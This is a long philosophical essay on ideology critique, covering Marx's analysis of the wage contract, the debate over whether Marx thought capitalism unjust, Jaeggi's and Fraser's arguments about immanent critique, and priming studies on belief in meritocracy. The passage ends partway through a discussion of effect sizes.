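# Ideology critique and the possibility that a society's professed ideals are distorted

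## What ideology critique says about professed ideals

Ideology critique is a kind of social criticism that examines whether the beliefs and values people use to justify their society help keep some of its members under the power of others. It goes back to Karl Marx and the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century German social theorists. Its targets have included religious doctrines, economic theories and professed ideals, which are the values a society publicly claims to live by, such as freedom, equality or reward for merit.

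Most critics of a society take its professed ideals for granted. They point out, for example, that a government praises free speech but jails journalists, and they demand that it do what it promised. This method is practical because officials cannot easily dismiss a rule they announced themselves. The American organiser Saul Alinsky made it a maxim for radicals: "Make the enemy live up to their own book of rules." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) quotes the line in explaining how people with little power turn official promises into demands.

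Ideology critics suspect that holding a society to its professed ideals can backfire. If the people in charge have, over generations, shaped an ideal to suit their own needs, a campaign to honour it more faithfully would strengthen them. For example, a medieval vassal who reproaches his lord for disloyalty has already accepted that loyalty between lords and vassals is the right ideal.

### Where the idea came from

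In its neutral sense, "ideology" means any political outlook, so liberals, conservatives and socialists each have one. In its critical sense, it means a set of socially caused beliefs, values or habits that help sustain domination and are faulty in some way. Domination here means power over others that they cannot effectively check or escape.

The word "ideology" originally meant a science of ideas. As Eagleton recounts in *Ideology* (1994), the French revolutionary aristocrat Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined it in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror. Tracy hoped to trace social beliefs back to the workings of the mind, then reform education and politics accordingly. He blamed error on the will, which makes people see what they want to see, and warned of sentiments that produce "a false and blind consciousness". He intended ideology to cure this. Napoleon, who found Tracy's circle politically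 inconvenient, turned the word into an insult. By 1801 he was publicly complaining of "windbags and ideologues", and in 1812 he blamed ideology for the ills of France.

Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels kept the term's pejorative sense and developed a theory around it. In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of 1846, they argued that the class which controls material production also controls "the means of mental production", so its ideas become the ruling ideas of the age. The ruling ideas were honour and loyalty under the aristocracy, and freedom and equality under the bourgeoisie, the owners of capital. This happens partly because a class that wants to displace its rulers needs allies, so it has to present its own interest as everyone's and put its ideas in universal form.

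Marx did not think of this as simple lying. In a marginal note in the manuscript, he wrote that the illusion of common interests is true at first, because a rising class shares an enemy with the other non-ruling classes and has not yet developed separate interests of its own. If he is right, an ideal such as equality could be fairly accurate in the year of a revolution and a cover for privilege two generations later, even if its wording never changed.

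The phrase "false consciousness" came later, in Engels's letter to Franz Mehring of July 1893. Engels was describing how theorists suppose that their ideas come only from earlier ideas and do not know their real motives. Such a thinker's beliefs may still be true, as McGrath (2024) points out in *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"*; the mistake is to think they were reached independently. Later Marxists broadened the phrase, which now usually means a mistaken view of one's society or interests that is due to one's place in that society. Many scholars doubt that dominated people are widely deceived in this way, and Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, calls the account of ideology built on that assumption "worthless". Marx himself left no finished theory of ideology. *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* identifies the beginnings of three theories in his work (ideology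 as superstructure, as ruling ideas and as false consciousness) and leaves open whether they are compatible.

The Frankfurt School is named after the city that housed the Institute for Social Research, which Max Horkheimer directed from 1930 and Theodor Adorno from 1958. Both men developed their views in dispute with the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had argued in 1929 that social position shapes every worldview, including that of anyone who accuses others of ideology. Horkheimer replied, as Margin Notes' *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas* sets out, that if all thought is ideological, calling someone's thought ideological is no longer an accusation. According to Bard-Rosenberg in *Adorno's Essay on Ideology*, he and Adorno also objected that Mannheim spoke of interests in general and never asked what they were or what role they played.

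Horkheimer and Adorno wanted to keep the accusation, and they looked for its basis in what a society claims about itself. This procedure, called immanent critique, starts from a society's own norms, shows that they conflict with themselves in practice, and revises them. The revision separates it from an ordinary charge of hypocrisy, which leaves the norm unchanged. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who described the purpose as making people "aware of hidden coercion" so that they can work out their true interests.

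### A label for the other side

Both Marxists and conservatives use the word "ideology". Conservatives apply it, much as Napoleon did, to any attempt to remake a society from an abstract doctrine. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that ideologies abridge practical experience, and that a class new to power might find such an abridgement useful. But he objected to doctrines that people bring into politics from elsewhere, such as war, religion or running a factory. He criticized opponents of planning too, describing *The Road to Serfdom*, the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek's attack on central planning, as "a plan to resist all planning".

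Liberals have worried more about dogmatism and unacknowledged bias, and have trusted education and open argument, as Tracy did. The American sociologist Daniel Bell hoped that "civil politics" would replace ideological politics. He defined a "total ideology" partly by its aim of transforming a whole way of life. Geuss remarked that this definition makes it artificially easy for liberals who are content with existing Western societies to deny that they have a total ideology.

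McGrath argues that each tradition picked out something real (murderous political enthusiasm with a scientific pretence, rationalisations for domination, or political outlooks in general), but that in everyday speech the three usages have merged into a folk theory. According to this theory, everybody has an ideology, which comes from their background and interests and blinds them to evidence. McGrath objects that someone who accepts the theory can explain an opponent's view instead of answering it, and has no particular reason to re-examine their own. McGrath would prefer to use "ideology" for a way of thinking in which a person shuts out counterevidence with the help of a theory about why the other side is so wrong.

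That description is close to what some ideology critics do, and they should take it seriously. But it can't replace the critical sense, because it leaves out the cases that matter most to a critic of professed ideals. People can reason fairly from the facts they have, listen to objections, and still hold beliefs that prop up those who rule them. McGrath's objection is better read as a demand for precision. Anyone who calls an ideal ideological should explain what is wrong with it, specifically enough that the charge could be shown to be wrong.

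### Three grounds for calling a belief ideological

Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) gives the standard list of faults that can make a belief ideological. The belief may be epistemically faulty, support domination, or have a discrediting origin.

Geuss lists several errors under the epistemic heading that differ from plain factual error. People may mistake a value judgement for a statement of fact, a social arrangement for a natural one, or the interest of one group for the interest of all. They may also overlook that a belief is self-fulfilling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who stop Black drivers more often because they believe these drivers are more likely to carry drugs, and then cite the resulting arrests as proof.

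The functional ground concerns a belief's effects. Geuss distinguishes supporting a form of rule from legitimating it, which means making it appear justified to those who live under it. The belief that a government is ruthless and that revolt is hopeless may keep the government in place without making it appear justified. Every society frustrates some of its members' wishes, and courts and tax offices rest on shared beliefs as much as tyrannies do. The critic must therefore say which power is objectionable before the fact that a belief supports it becomes a reason to give the belief up. To claim that a belief exists *because* it serves the rulers, the critic must also identify a process that spreads useful beliefs and weeds out the rest.

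The best-known objection to criticism by origin, or genealogy, is that the source of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Geuss saw one narrow way to answer this objection. Some beliefs may rest on a motive that the believer could not admit without seeing that there was no reason to hold the belief. Suppose a master is sure that his servants are happiest in service, but believes this only because it spares him guilt. Once he admits that motive, he has no reason left to hold the belief. Geuss allowed that one might wonder whether such cases really exist. Even in such a case, the genealogy shows only that the master has no grounds for his belief. The servants might still be happy, and someone would have to ask them to find out.

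The three faults can come apart, and a true belief can do ideological work. Take a serf who believes that the lord's soldiers keep bandits out of the village. The belief is correct and the serf has good evidence for it. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that such a person might generalise from the village to the whole of society and conclude that peasants without lords would live in misery and violence. That would be an error. But the belief can help the lord with no error at all. If every discussion of the dues that villagers owe turns to the protection they receive, nobody gets round to asking why they may not carry arms themselves. Geuss makes room for this when he notes that a body of beliefs may mask a social conflict by diverting attention from it, and need contain nothing false. Checking the facts would leave the lord's position exactly where it was. (The serf shows only what is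 possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy complains that Elster's examples are all of academics, who either make this mistake themselves or assume that the oppressed must have made it.)

### Four ways an ideal can go wrong

The problem with a professed ideal can be how people practise it, whom they apply it to, what it asks for, or whether anyone sincerely holds it.

The simplest case is a sound ideal that people violate, as when a country professes impartial justice but its judges take bribes. The country needs enforcement through audits, prosecutions and a free press, but it doesn't need to rethink the concept of justice. A critic who declares impartiality itself a sham harms the victims of the bribery, because they lose the standard they were appealing to.

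Enforcing an ideal achieves little when people apply it only to some. The epigraph to the philosopher Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997) is the saying "When white people say 'justice,' they mean 'just us.'" Officials who understand justice this way may follow their rules scrupulously, so the dispute is about who counts, and the remedy is to extend the ideal to the people it left out. Sometimes this requires changing the ideal itself. For example, the ideal of a citizen who devotes his days to public affairs may presuppose that someone else cooks his dinner, in which case it cannot be extended to the cook as it stands.

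In other cases, power has shaped the content of the ideal itself. The vassal's loyalty is one example, and Marx brought the same charge against the freedom to sell one's labour for a wage. The earlier remedies fail here because stricter enforcement tightens the bond and wider application binds more people. The critic has to revise or drop the ideal, and carries a heavier burden of proof than in the other cases because many people will sincerely cherish it. A rough check is to imagine that everyone lived up to the ideal. If the domination would shrink, the problem probably lies in the practice, but if it would survive intact, the ideal's content deserves suspicion.

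People may profess an ideal that hardly anyone believes. The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads people to say in public what they do not believe. Refuting such an ideal achieves little, because there is hardly anyone to persuade. People keep professing it because dissent is unsafe or because they don't know that their neighbours share their doubts. Even rulers may be deceived, because they hear mostly from flatterers and so underestimate the opposition.

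An observer at a public ceremony could not tell these situations apart, because the speeches and applause would be much the same in each. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as what people say when they feel safe, or what happened to the powerful when practice improved. One ideal can also have several faults at once.

### By whose standard?

A critic who says that an ideal has gone wrong needs a standard to judge it by. An internal standard comes from the norms or practices of the society under criticism. An external standard, such as the principle that suffering matters equally whoever undergoes it, has an authority that does not depend on anything particular to that society. If power has shaped a society's ideals, it may also have shaped the internal standard. An external standard avoids that problem only if somebody can defend it, both to the people judged by it and against the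 suspicion that it is merely another society's ideology.

Tracy's circle ran into the second difficulty. They judged French society by Reason, which they took to be timeless, but Eagleton asks whether it was anything more than a newly dominant class's style of thinking. Pragmatist philosophers go further, holding that no standpoint exists outside every culture, and that if one did, it would be too remote from anyone's life to influence it. Eagleton thinks this argument proves too much, because critics can work from inside a culture, at the points where its own commitments conflict. That is a fair answer where such conflicts exist, but it helps less in a society whose ideals are compatible with its hierarchy.

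A more modest proposal is that the critic can use a society's ordinary practices of justification, more consistently and with better information than most people do, without needing a special vantage point. Buchanan and Levinson (2025) object in *Theories of Ideology* that ideology may have distorted those practices, for instance by excluding women or people of colour from the discussion, and that even good reasoning is unreliable when ideology has supplied false premises.

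They recommend turning to history, and to people who saw past the prevailing view while living under it, such as the first British abolitionists. In earlier work on such "moral pioneers", Buchanan found that they tended to be well placed socially and able to withstand the consequences of dissent. These cases are good evidence that people can criticise an ideology from within, but weaker evidence about which standard to use, because later readers rely on moral standards they already hold when they judge the abolitionists to be pioneers rather than cranks.

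## Freedom and equality in the wage contract

Marx's main example of an ideal that power had shaped was the freedom to sell one's labour. Serfs owed their lord work because of their inherited status, whereas wage workers agreed to an employer's terms and could leave when the contract ended. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx asked how employers could still live off other people's work under this arrangement. Part of the answer was unfair treatment. Until 1875 an English court could jail a worker for breaking a labour contract, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil claim. But Marx set such abuses aside and assumed that the law treats both parties alike and that every employer pays in full, because he wanted to show that exploitation would continue even then.

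### How a fair exchange yields a profit

On Marx's account, a worker sells labour-power, his capacity to work. To sell it he must own his person, and he must sell it by the day or the week, since a man who sold it once and for all would become a slave. He must also have nothing else to sell. A shoemaker with leather, tools and enough food to last until he sells his boots can make a living from them, but someone without these things has to sell his labour-power. Marx calls such a worker "free in the double sense" because he is free to sell his labour-power and free of everything he would need to work for himself.

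Marx held the labour theory of value, according to which a commodity's value depends on the labour time normally needed to produce it. The value of labour-power is therefore the value of the food, clothing, fuel and housing that a worker and his children need, by the customary standard of their country. Marx supposes that a day's supply of these goods takes six hours to produce and costs three shillings, and that a cotton spinner hires himself out for that sum. He admits that these figures are arbitrary.

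| | If the spinner works 6 hours | If the spinner works 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s. (10 lb) | 20s. (20 lb) |
| Wear on the spindles | 2s. | 4s. |
| Wage | 3s. | 3s. |
| Total cost | 15s. | 27s. |
| Value of the yarn | 15s. | 30s. |
| Surplus for the employer | none | 3s. |

In six hours the spinner adds three shillings of value to the cotton, which equals his wage for the day, so the employer would make no profit if work stopped there. But the employer has bought the use of the spinner's labour-power for the whole twelve-hour working day. In the second six hours the spinner adds another three shillings and gets no more pay. The cotton and the spindles add only what they cost to the value of the yarn, so the profit comes from the gap between the price of a day's labour-power and the value that a day's labour produces.

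Neither the employer nor the worker breaks a rule, since the employer pays the full value of the worker's labour power and buyers may use what they have bought. Marx calls the gap between that value and the value the worker produces "good luck for the buyer" and denies that it injures the seller.

Marx did not regard freedom and equality as lies. In the labour market, he wrote, "There alone rule Freedom, Equality, Property and Bentham", using the name of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham as a byword for self-interest. This description of the market is ironic but accurate, because worker and employer both consent and exchange equal values. It misleads people who take it for a description of their whole relationship. Once they have struck their bargain, the employer gives orders, the worker carries them out, and the product belongs to the employer. Marx thought that free-traders made this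 mistake when they judged capitalist society by a standard taken from the market.

The wage contract can seem free and equal without anyone deceiving the people who make it. Buying and selling happen in public, while work happens out of sight inside the factory. A daily wage also looks like payment for all twelve hours of the working day. Later in *Capital*, Marx contrasts this with the position of serfs, who could see which work was unpaid because they worked some days on their own plots and others on the lord's land. Many later Marxists treat misleading appearances of this sort, which arise from economic life without propaganda, as the core of ideology, but Marx did not use the word that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about his related discussion of commodity fetishism, the tendency of a market society to appear to its members as something mysterious with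 powers of its own.

### The argument without the labour theory of value

Most economists now reject the labour theory of value. They explain prices by supply and demand, and they think a price has to cover machinery, waiting and risk. If they are right, the table does not prove that the employer's three shillings came out of the spinner's unpaid hours. Some or all of the money might be payment for providing the spindles, or for bearing the risk that the yarn would not sell.

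Marx had another argument, which does not depend on any theory of prices. In 1875 the German workers' parties drafted a joint programme that opened by calling labour the source of all wealth. Marx objected in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that nature is also a source of wealth, and that employers have good reason to prefer crediting labour alone. If labour needs land and materials, then a person who owns only labour-power depends on those who own them, and "can only work with their permission, hence live only with their permission."

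According to this argument, a woman with no land, tools or savings has to use someone else's to live. She is free to choose which employer to work for, but not to refuse them all. Employers can usually wait longer than she can, so they can get her to accept hours, orders and a share of the product that she would refuse if she had something to fall back on.

In *Exploitation* (1995), the American philosopher Allen Wood defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and he applies this account to wage labour. He denies that exploitation is unjust by definition, but thinks that people consider it shameful to exploit others and degrading to be exploited.

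The restated argument is easier to defend than the original but proves less. The labour theory implies that every profitable firm exploits its workers, whereas on the new version the amount of exploitation depends on how badly the worker needs the job. A farm labourer in a village with one landowner is far more vulnerable than an engineer with a year's salary in the bank and three other offers. Unemployment benefit, savings and a choice of employers all reduce this vulnerability, and researchers can measure each of them. In some labour markets, very little vulnerability may remain.

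### The market liberal's reply

Market liberals answer that a voluntary exchange leaves both sides better off, at least in their own judgment, since otherwise one of them would have refused it. The spinner prefers three shillings to a free day, and he would be worse off if the mill closed. Marx has the employer defend the exchange by saying that he could have squandered his money but put it to productive use, that he supplied the materials without which the spinner could have made nothing, and that he did the work of supervision. Marx replies mostly with ridicule. He describes the overseer and the manager, who actually supervise, trying to hide their smiles. His more serious answer is that the employer has already recovered the value of his materials in the price of the yarn. That answer relies on the labour theory of value, so a reader who rejects the theory has no reason to accept it.

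Liberals can add that employers compete for workers. If each spinner brings in three shillings more than he costs, a rival mill can gain by offering him a wage of three and a half. Real wages in the industrial countries have risen several times over since 1867, as one would expect if employers compete this way. Marx allowed that the customary standard of living could rise, but he gave no comparable reason to expect that it would.

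They also insist that wage labour is very different from serfdom. A worker who can leave has a protection against a brutal master that no serf had. Marx agreed that the difference was real. In a footnote he described peonage in Mexico, where landowners advanced money to labourers who had to repay it in work. The debt passed from parents to children until whole families were in effect property. He called this slavery in disguise, and noted that countries with free labour limit the length of labour contracts by law.

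The liberal reply does not fully answer the restated argument, because an exchange can benefit both sides and still exploit one of them. For example, if a boatman demands a drowning man's house in exchange for rescuing him, both end up better off than if the boatman had rowed past. The reply does show that abolishing the bargain without putting something better in its place harms the worker.

Libertarians also argue that everyone's options are limited by something, and that a choice among poor options is still voluntary as long as nobody acted wrongly in limiting them. Marx thought that people had acted wrongly. His history of early capitalism describes how landowners drove peasants off common land by force, which left many people with nothing to sell but their labour. But this complaint concerns only how some owners acquired their property. Geras (1989), in *The Controversy About Marx and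 Justice*, points out that one could imagine a capitalism with cleaner origins, and that Marx meant his charge to apply to that as well.

### Did Marx think capitalism unjust?

If Marx condemned the wage contract as unjust, he must have had a standard of justice other than the market's own rules, because the contract satisfies those rules. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether he had one.

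Wood argues in a 1972 article, and again in *Marx and Kant on Capitalist Exploitation* (2017), that Marx thought capitalism exploits workers without treating them unjustly. *Did Marx really think that capitalism is unjust?* (Pleasants 2022) sets out the reasoning. According to Marx's theory of history, each way of organising production gives rise to the legal and moral ideas that help it to run. Principles of justice therefore belong to a particular economic system, and no one can judge a system from a standpoint outside all of them. Wood says that condemning capitalism by the principles of a future communist society would be "mistaken, confused, and without foundation". Pleasants compares the market to a game, as Hayek did. The rules of football determine what counts as a goal, so it would be absurd to complain that goals scored under those rules are not real goals.

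Marx's remarks often support this reading. He called talk of fair distribution "obsolete verbal rubbish". He had to put some phrases about duty and right into the rules of the First International, the workers' association he helped to lead, but he told Engels he had placed them where they could do no harm.

The philosopher Ziyad Husami replied to Wood in 1978 that Marx was being ironic when he said the seller suffers no injustice, and that Marx judged capitalism by the principles of the society he hoped would succeed it. Wood answered that a writer can be ironic about a transaction and still mean that it is not unjust. Pleasants finds this plausible and suggests that Marx may have aimed the irony at the economists who celebrated the wage contract.

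Geras relies on different passages, in which Marx says that employers rob their workers and speaks of "loot", "booty" and a surplus product that employers have embezzled. The employer steals nothing by the rules of the market, as Marx took care to show, so if he really thought that the employer steals, he must have been applying some other standard. Geras credits this argument to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. He then goes through seven attempts to explain the passages away, for example as mere rhetoric, and finds that each assumes Marx could not have meant what he wrote. Geras is just as unwilling to explain away the passages on Wood's side. He concludes that Marx did think capitalism unjust, but "did not think he thought so". When Marx wrote about justice directly, he had in mind only the prevailing legal rules and the distribution of incomes, and the wage contract was just by that narrow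 definition.

The *Critique of the Gotha Programme* contains the best evidence that Marx also had a wider idea. He imagines the first stage of a communist society. After deductions for things like new equipment, schools and support for people who can't work, each worker receives a certificate for the hours worked and exchanges it for goods that took the same time to make. No one lives off property any more, and the equal exchange that capitalism promised is real. Marx calls this an advance and then lists its defects. A strong worker earns more than a weak one, and a worker with several children has less for each person than a worker with none. Applying an equal standard to unequal people produces what he calls "a right of inequality, in its content". He expected a later, richer society to follow instead the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!"

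Marx ranks the rules when he calls one an advance on another and then finds defects in the better one. Geras infers that he ranked them by a standard of fairness. Scholars on Wood's side reply that the last rule is not a principle of justice, since Marx expected abundance to remove the conflicts that make such principles necessary. They quote his remark that "Right can never be higher than the economic structure of society". Geras takes that remark to be about what a society can put into practice at a given time, which fits the surrounding paragraphs well.

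Wood's side also has trouble explaining what Marx did object to. They usually answer that he condemned capitalism for stunting people's freedom and self-development. But on Marx's theory, ideas of freedom come from the economy just as ideas of justice do, and Geras sees no ground for treating the two differently. Pleasants defends a weaker claim than Wood's, that an economic system supplies the standards people ordinarily use but does not settle what is in fact just. This is easier to believe, and it leaves a critic free to look for other standards. The comparison with football also supports using other standards, since doctors can criticise the rules of a game for the head injuries it causes without misunderstanding what a goal is.

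In *Marx and Justice Again*, McCarney praises Geras's survey but has doubts about the inconsistency it attributes to Marx. In *Does Marx Take Capitalism As 'Just'?* (2023), Zhongqiao Duan challenged Wood's use of the texts, and Wood responded in *Does Marx hold that capitalism is unjust?*. Geras's reading accounts for more of what Marx wrote, but it implies that Marx misunderstood his own position. On either reading, Marx judged the wage contract by more than the rules of the market.

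### Jaeggi: changing the norm along with the practice

Not everyone accepts that Marx needed a standard from outside capitalism to criticize it. The dissertation *Justice and Marx's "Capital"*, for example, argues that exploitation in nineteenth-century Europe violated capitalism's own norms of freedom, equality, property and mutual advantage. The Frankfurt School philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has developed the most careful account of how exploitation could violate these norms even when everyone follows the rules.

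Jaeggi holds that freedom and equality are effective norms in a capitalist society. The labour market could not operate without them, because employers need people who are entitled to make contracts and can be held to them. Yet a market based on these norms also produces dependence and inequality. Only demanding stricter observance of the norms would perpetuate these problems, and abandoning the norms would deprive workers of something they value and use. Jaeggi concludes that both the practice and the norm have to change. For instance, freedom might come to include a say in how one's workplace is run, which would also require different workplaces.

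Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, compares two eighteenth-century feminist arguments for women's education. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that educated women make better wives and mothers, which appealed to standards her readers already held. Olympe de Gouges argued that women should have an education because they are men's equals, which required readers to adopt a new standard. A critic who may use only the norms a society already contains seems confined to Wollstonecraft's kind of argument. Jaeggi's method is supposed to make de Gouges's kind possible too, by deriving the new norm from the failure of the old one. Marx described the same ambition in an 1843 letter: "We develop new principles for the world out of the world's own principles."

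The failure must be of a particular kind. Rachel Fraser defines a norm as structurally self-undermining when adopting it gives rise to violations of it. Jaeggi's example, taken from Hegel, is a society that expects its members to earn their living and their place in the community through paid work, but whose labour market regularly leaves many of them unemployed. Fraser also gives the example of an ideal of merit whose winners hand their advantages on to their children. It is less clear how a critic gets from such a contradiction to a better norm, and Fraser doubts that anyone could fully specify this.

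### Fraser's case against immanent critique

Fraser, a philosopher at Oxford, begins with three challenges that any social critic has to meet. To meet the challenge of normative authority, the critic must explain why anybody should obey her principle. Etiquette once required people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, but someone who ignores the rule does nothing wrong. To meet the challenge of epistemic authority, she must explain how she knows that her principles are the binding ones, when they may be illusions that serve her class. To meet the challenge of practical authority, she must show that the people she addresses would treat her principle as a reason to act, because otherwise her criticism has no political use.

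Many English-speaking philosophers answer the first challenge by saying that some moral principles are simply true, or that the binding principles are those reasonable people would agree to under suitable conditions. Immanent critics find the first answer dogmatic. They repeat Hegel's objection to the second, that nobody could tell which conditions are suitable without already knowing which principles are right. They hope to do better by starting from norms people already live by, which gives them an obvious advantage on the third challenge. All three challenges apply equally to a critic who relies on standards of good reasoning instead of moral standards.

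Fraser then asks what is wrong with a society whose norms undermine themselves. The fault is easier to identify in a person. Suppose John adopts a rule for revising his beliefs in the light of evidence, and the rule makes him so nervous that he can no longer revise them. John is being irrational, because he has set himself an aim and made himself unable to achieve it. But a society does not adopt norms to achieve an aim, at least not in the way John does. Nor does it help to say that a society "aims" at whatever it normally produces. In that sense a car engine aims at producing heat and contains a cooling system that works against this aim, yet nothing is wrong with the engine.

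She supports the point with two cases from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Three experts advise a government on global warming and settle each question by majority vote.

| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, temperatures will rise by at least 1.5 °C | Temperatures will rise by at least 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
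| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the panel as a whole accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Fraser thinks that the panel has made a mistake and ought to correct it. If a pollster put the same questions to members of the public and got the same pattern, Fraser would see no mistake, as long as each person's answers were consistent. She suggests that the experts share a project and so form something like a single agent, whereas the people in the poll do not. A capitalist society resembles an ecosystem more than a committee, so if demands for coherence apply only to agents, a contradiction in such a society is not in itself a fault.

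Critics can argue that societies are agents, since people hold them responsible for things such as climate change. Fraser answers that a group can be responsible without being an agent. For example, hundreds of hikers who never meet may together wear away a mountain path. She admits she has no decisive proof that societies are not agents. But a critic whose case depends on the claim that they are will persuade only people who share this unusual belief, so the method loses some of the practical authority that made it attractive.

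The other way out is to say that contradictions are bad because of their effects. They make societies unstable, for instance, and societies should be stable. Fraser replies that if the critic does not claim that stability has any authority, showing that contradictions cause instability is no criticism. If the critic does claim this, she has to explain where that authority comes from, and she will find it hard to do so from the particular history of the society she is criticising, so she has brought in an external standard. The same objection applies to the principle that a society should not raise expectations it can't meet.

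### Replies to Fraser

Titus Stahl, another defender of immanent critique, had argued that commitment to a norm gives people at least a weak reason to follow it. Fraser considers a community committed to punishing women for sex before marriage. Stahl accepts that its members have a reason to carry out the punishment, but says that moral reasons easily outweigh it. Fraser objects that he is relying on the moral reasons that immanent critics hoped to do without. She also denies that the commitment gives them any reason at all. If I adopt, for no reason, a rule against wearing matching socks, I should not break the rule while still holding it, but I can resolve the conflict by dropping the rule.

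A government that discovers a conflict between its ideal of free labour and its labour market could restore consistency by reforming the market or by ceasing to profess the ideal. Consistency alone does not favour reform, and workers stand to lose a great deal if the government abandons the ideal.

A subtler reply is that some norms are part of the idea of a practice. Someone who isn't supposed to try for checkmate is not playing chess, and perhaps a group of people who aren't supposed to keep their common life stable are not a society. Fraser responds with the philosopher David Enoch's objection that such a norm binds only those who have a reason to take part in the practice. Someone who wants a toaster as a paperweight, for example, can ignore the standards for good toasters. Jaeggi had pointed out that people can decline to play chess but find themselves in a society whether they like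 it or not. But being unable to leave a role doesn't make its demands legitimate, as Fraser shows with the Handmaids in Margaret Atwood's novel, whom a regime forces to bear children for its officials. That answer seems right, and it counts equally against any defence of the wage contract which says that market rules bind people because everyone has to live by them.

The most promising reply gives up part of the original ambition. Fraser suggests that immanent critics could keep looking for contradictions but stop claiming that this technique supplies its own authority. They could then say openly that unemployment is bad because it leaves people poor and humiliated, and use the contradiction to show that the society's arrangements keep causing it. Fraser regards this as a considerable retreat from what the tradition had promised. But the critic of the wage contract loses fairly little, because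 workers who were told that effort would secure them a living, and who planned their lives accordingly, have a complaint whether or not society is an agent.

A labour market also involves more agency than the comparison with an opinion poll suggests. Parliaments write the laws on contract, courts enforce them, and governments proclaim the freedom of labour. These bodies resemble the expert panel, and it is fair to ask them to be consistent. This narrows Fraser's objection but doesn't remove it, because a consistent government may still be a bad one.

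### The first test

Jaeggi's method still leaves a question that anyone can ask about a professed ideal: does following the ideal regularly produce violations of it? The violations must be regular because any ideal will sometimes fail. A critic who answers yes should be able to explain how following the ideal leads to violations, and to show that they don't disappear as people follow it more closely.

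Mexican peonage, as Marx describes it, clearly fails the test. A labourer freely accepted an advance, the debt grew beyond what he could work off, and his children inherited it. Enforcing every contract would have kept those families in bondage. People who valued free labour therefore had a reason to limit freedom of contract. Mexico did so when President Benito Juárez abolished peonage.

Whether ordinary wage labour breaches a society's ideal of freedom depends on what the society means by freedom. If it means only that no one signs under threat of force, the labour market does not breach the ideal, since workers sign each contract freely and for a limited time. If it means that nobody should have to live at another person's discretion, the market may breach it every day. Most societies that praise free contracts also forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, even willingly and at a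 good price, so they must already value something besides consent. This is a reply to critics who could say that Marx introduced the second meaning without acknowledging it.

How often breaches in this wider sense occur is an empirical question, and the evidence could support either side. If workers with savings, unemployment benefit or a strong union can refuse bad terms, while their contracts remain as free as anyone else's, the problem is how property and security are distributed, and liberals can fix it without giving up the ideal. If employers use their profits to weaken these protections and workers become dependent again as a result, Marx's case becomes much stronger.

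A bad ideal can also pass this test. The vassal's loyalty passes because a lord who rewards it gets more loyalty, and no contradiction ever appears.

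## Reward for merit: does believing in it make people accept inequality?

Reward for merit is the ideal that jobs, income and standing should go to people for their ability and effort, regardless of family background. The British sociologist Michael Young popularized the word "meritocracy" in 1958 with a satire about a future Britain whose rulers are sure they have earned their position. Most people now use the word as praise. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) cites surveys in which most Americans said that rewards should follow merit and that they already do.

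Fraser imagines two critics of a society that professes to reward merit. One complains that birth still counts for more than talent or hard work, so the society should do more to live up to its ideal. The other replies that no society could live up to it for long, because the winners pass their advantages on to their children. Fraser uses both complaints as illustrations, without endorsing either.

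The second complaint depends partly on what "merit" means. Suppose two equally able girls sit an entrance examination. One girl's parents, who did well in the same examination years ago, pay for a tutor who raises her mark by ten points, and she gets the place. The examiners have honoured the ideal if merit means what a candidate can do on the day, but not if it means talent and effort, because money bought the place. Defenders of the ideal often appeal to talent and effort to explain why it is just, but schools and employers can usually measure only what a candidate can do on the day.

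How quickly inherited advantage builds up depends on what money can buy. Good public schools, inheritance taxes and smaller pay gaps would slow it, so the second critic needs evidence about a particular society before calling the outcome inevitable. The first critic could support the same measures as ways to honour the ideal.

Such measures might not address a further complaint, which is that belief in merit may make inequality seem legitimate. People who would otherwise object to a large pay gap may conclude that those at the top must deserve it. Psychologists have tried to test whether belief in merit has this effect.

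### Experiments that bring merit to mind

People who believe that their society rewards merit are more likely to deny that discrimination exists. But a comfortable life might encourage both, so this correlation does not show that the belief causes the denial. Experimenters therefore remind some randomly chosen people of merit, a technique called priming, and compare their judgements with those of people who were not reminded. *Primes and Consequences* (Madeira, Costa-Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reviews 33 such experiments and reports many of the results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

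In 2007 the psychologists Shannon McCoy and Brenda Major published a method that researchers reused in six later studies. Participants had five minutes to turn twenty jumbled sets of five words into four-word sentences. Some were given sentences about merit, such as "Effort leads to prosperity", and others were given neutral ones. In a pilot with 32 people, those given the merit sentences agreed more strongly that individuals can rise in American society (*d* = 0.77).

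In the first main experiment, participants explained a rejection. Women who had worked on the merit sentences blamed themselves more than discrimination, while other women blamed the two about equally. Men who had worked on neutral sentences mostly blamed themselves, but men who had worked on merit sentences did not.

In the second experiment, women judged the treatment of a female candidate. When the experimenters attributed it to sexism, women who had worked on the merit sentences saw much less prejudice against her than other women did (*d* = −3.50) and agreed more with stereotypes about women (*d* = 2.52). When the experimenters did not mention sexism, the sentences made almost no difference.

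Effects of that size are hard to believe. Five minutes of word puzzles are unlikely to have changed opinions by three and a half standard deviations, when the average difference in height between men and women is about two. The margin of error for the first figure runs from 2.11 to 4.90, which implies only about ten women in each group. The direction of the effect may be right, but the size is not reliable.

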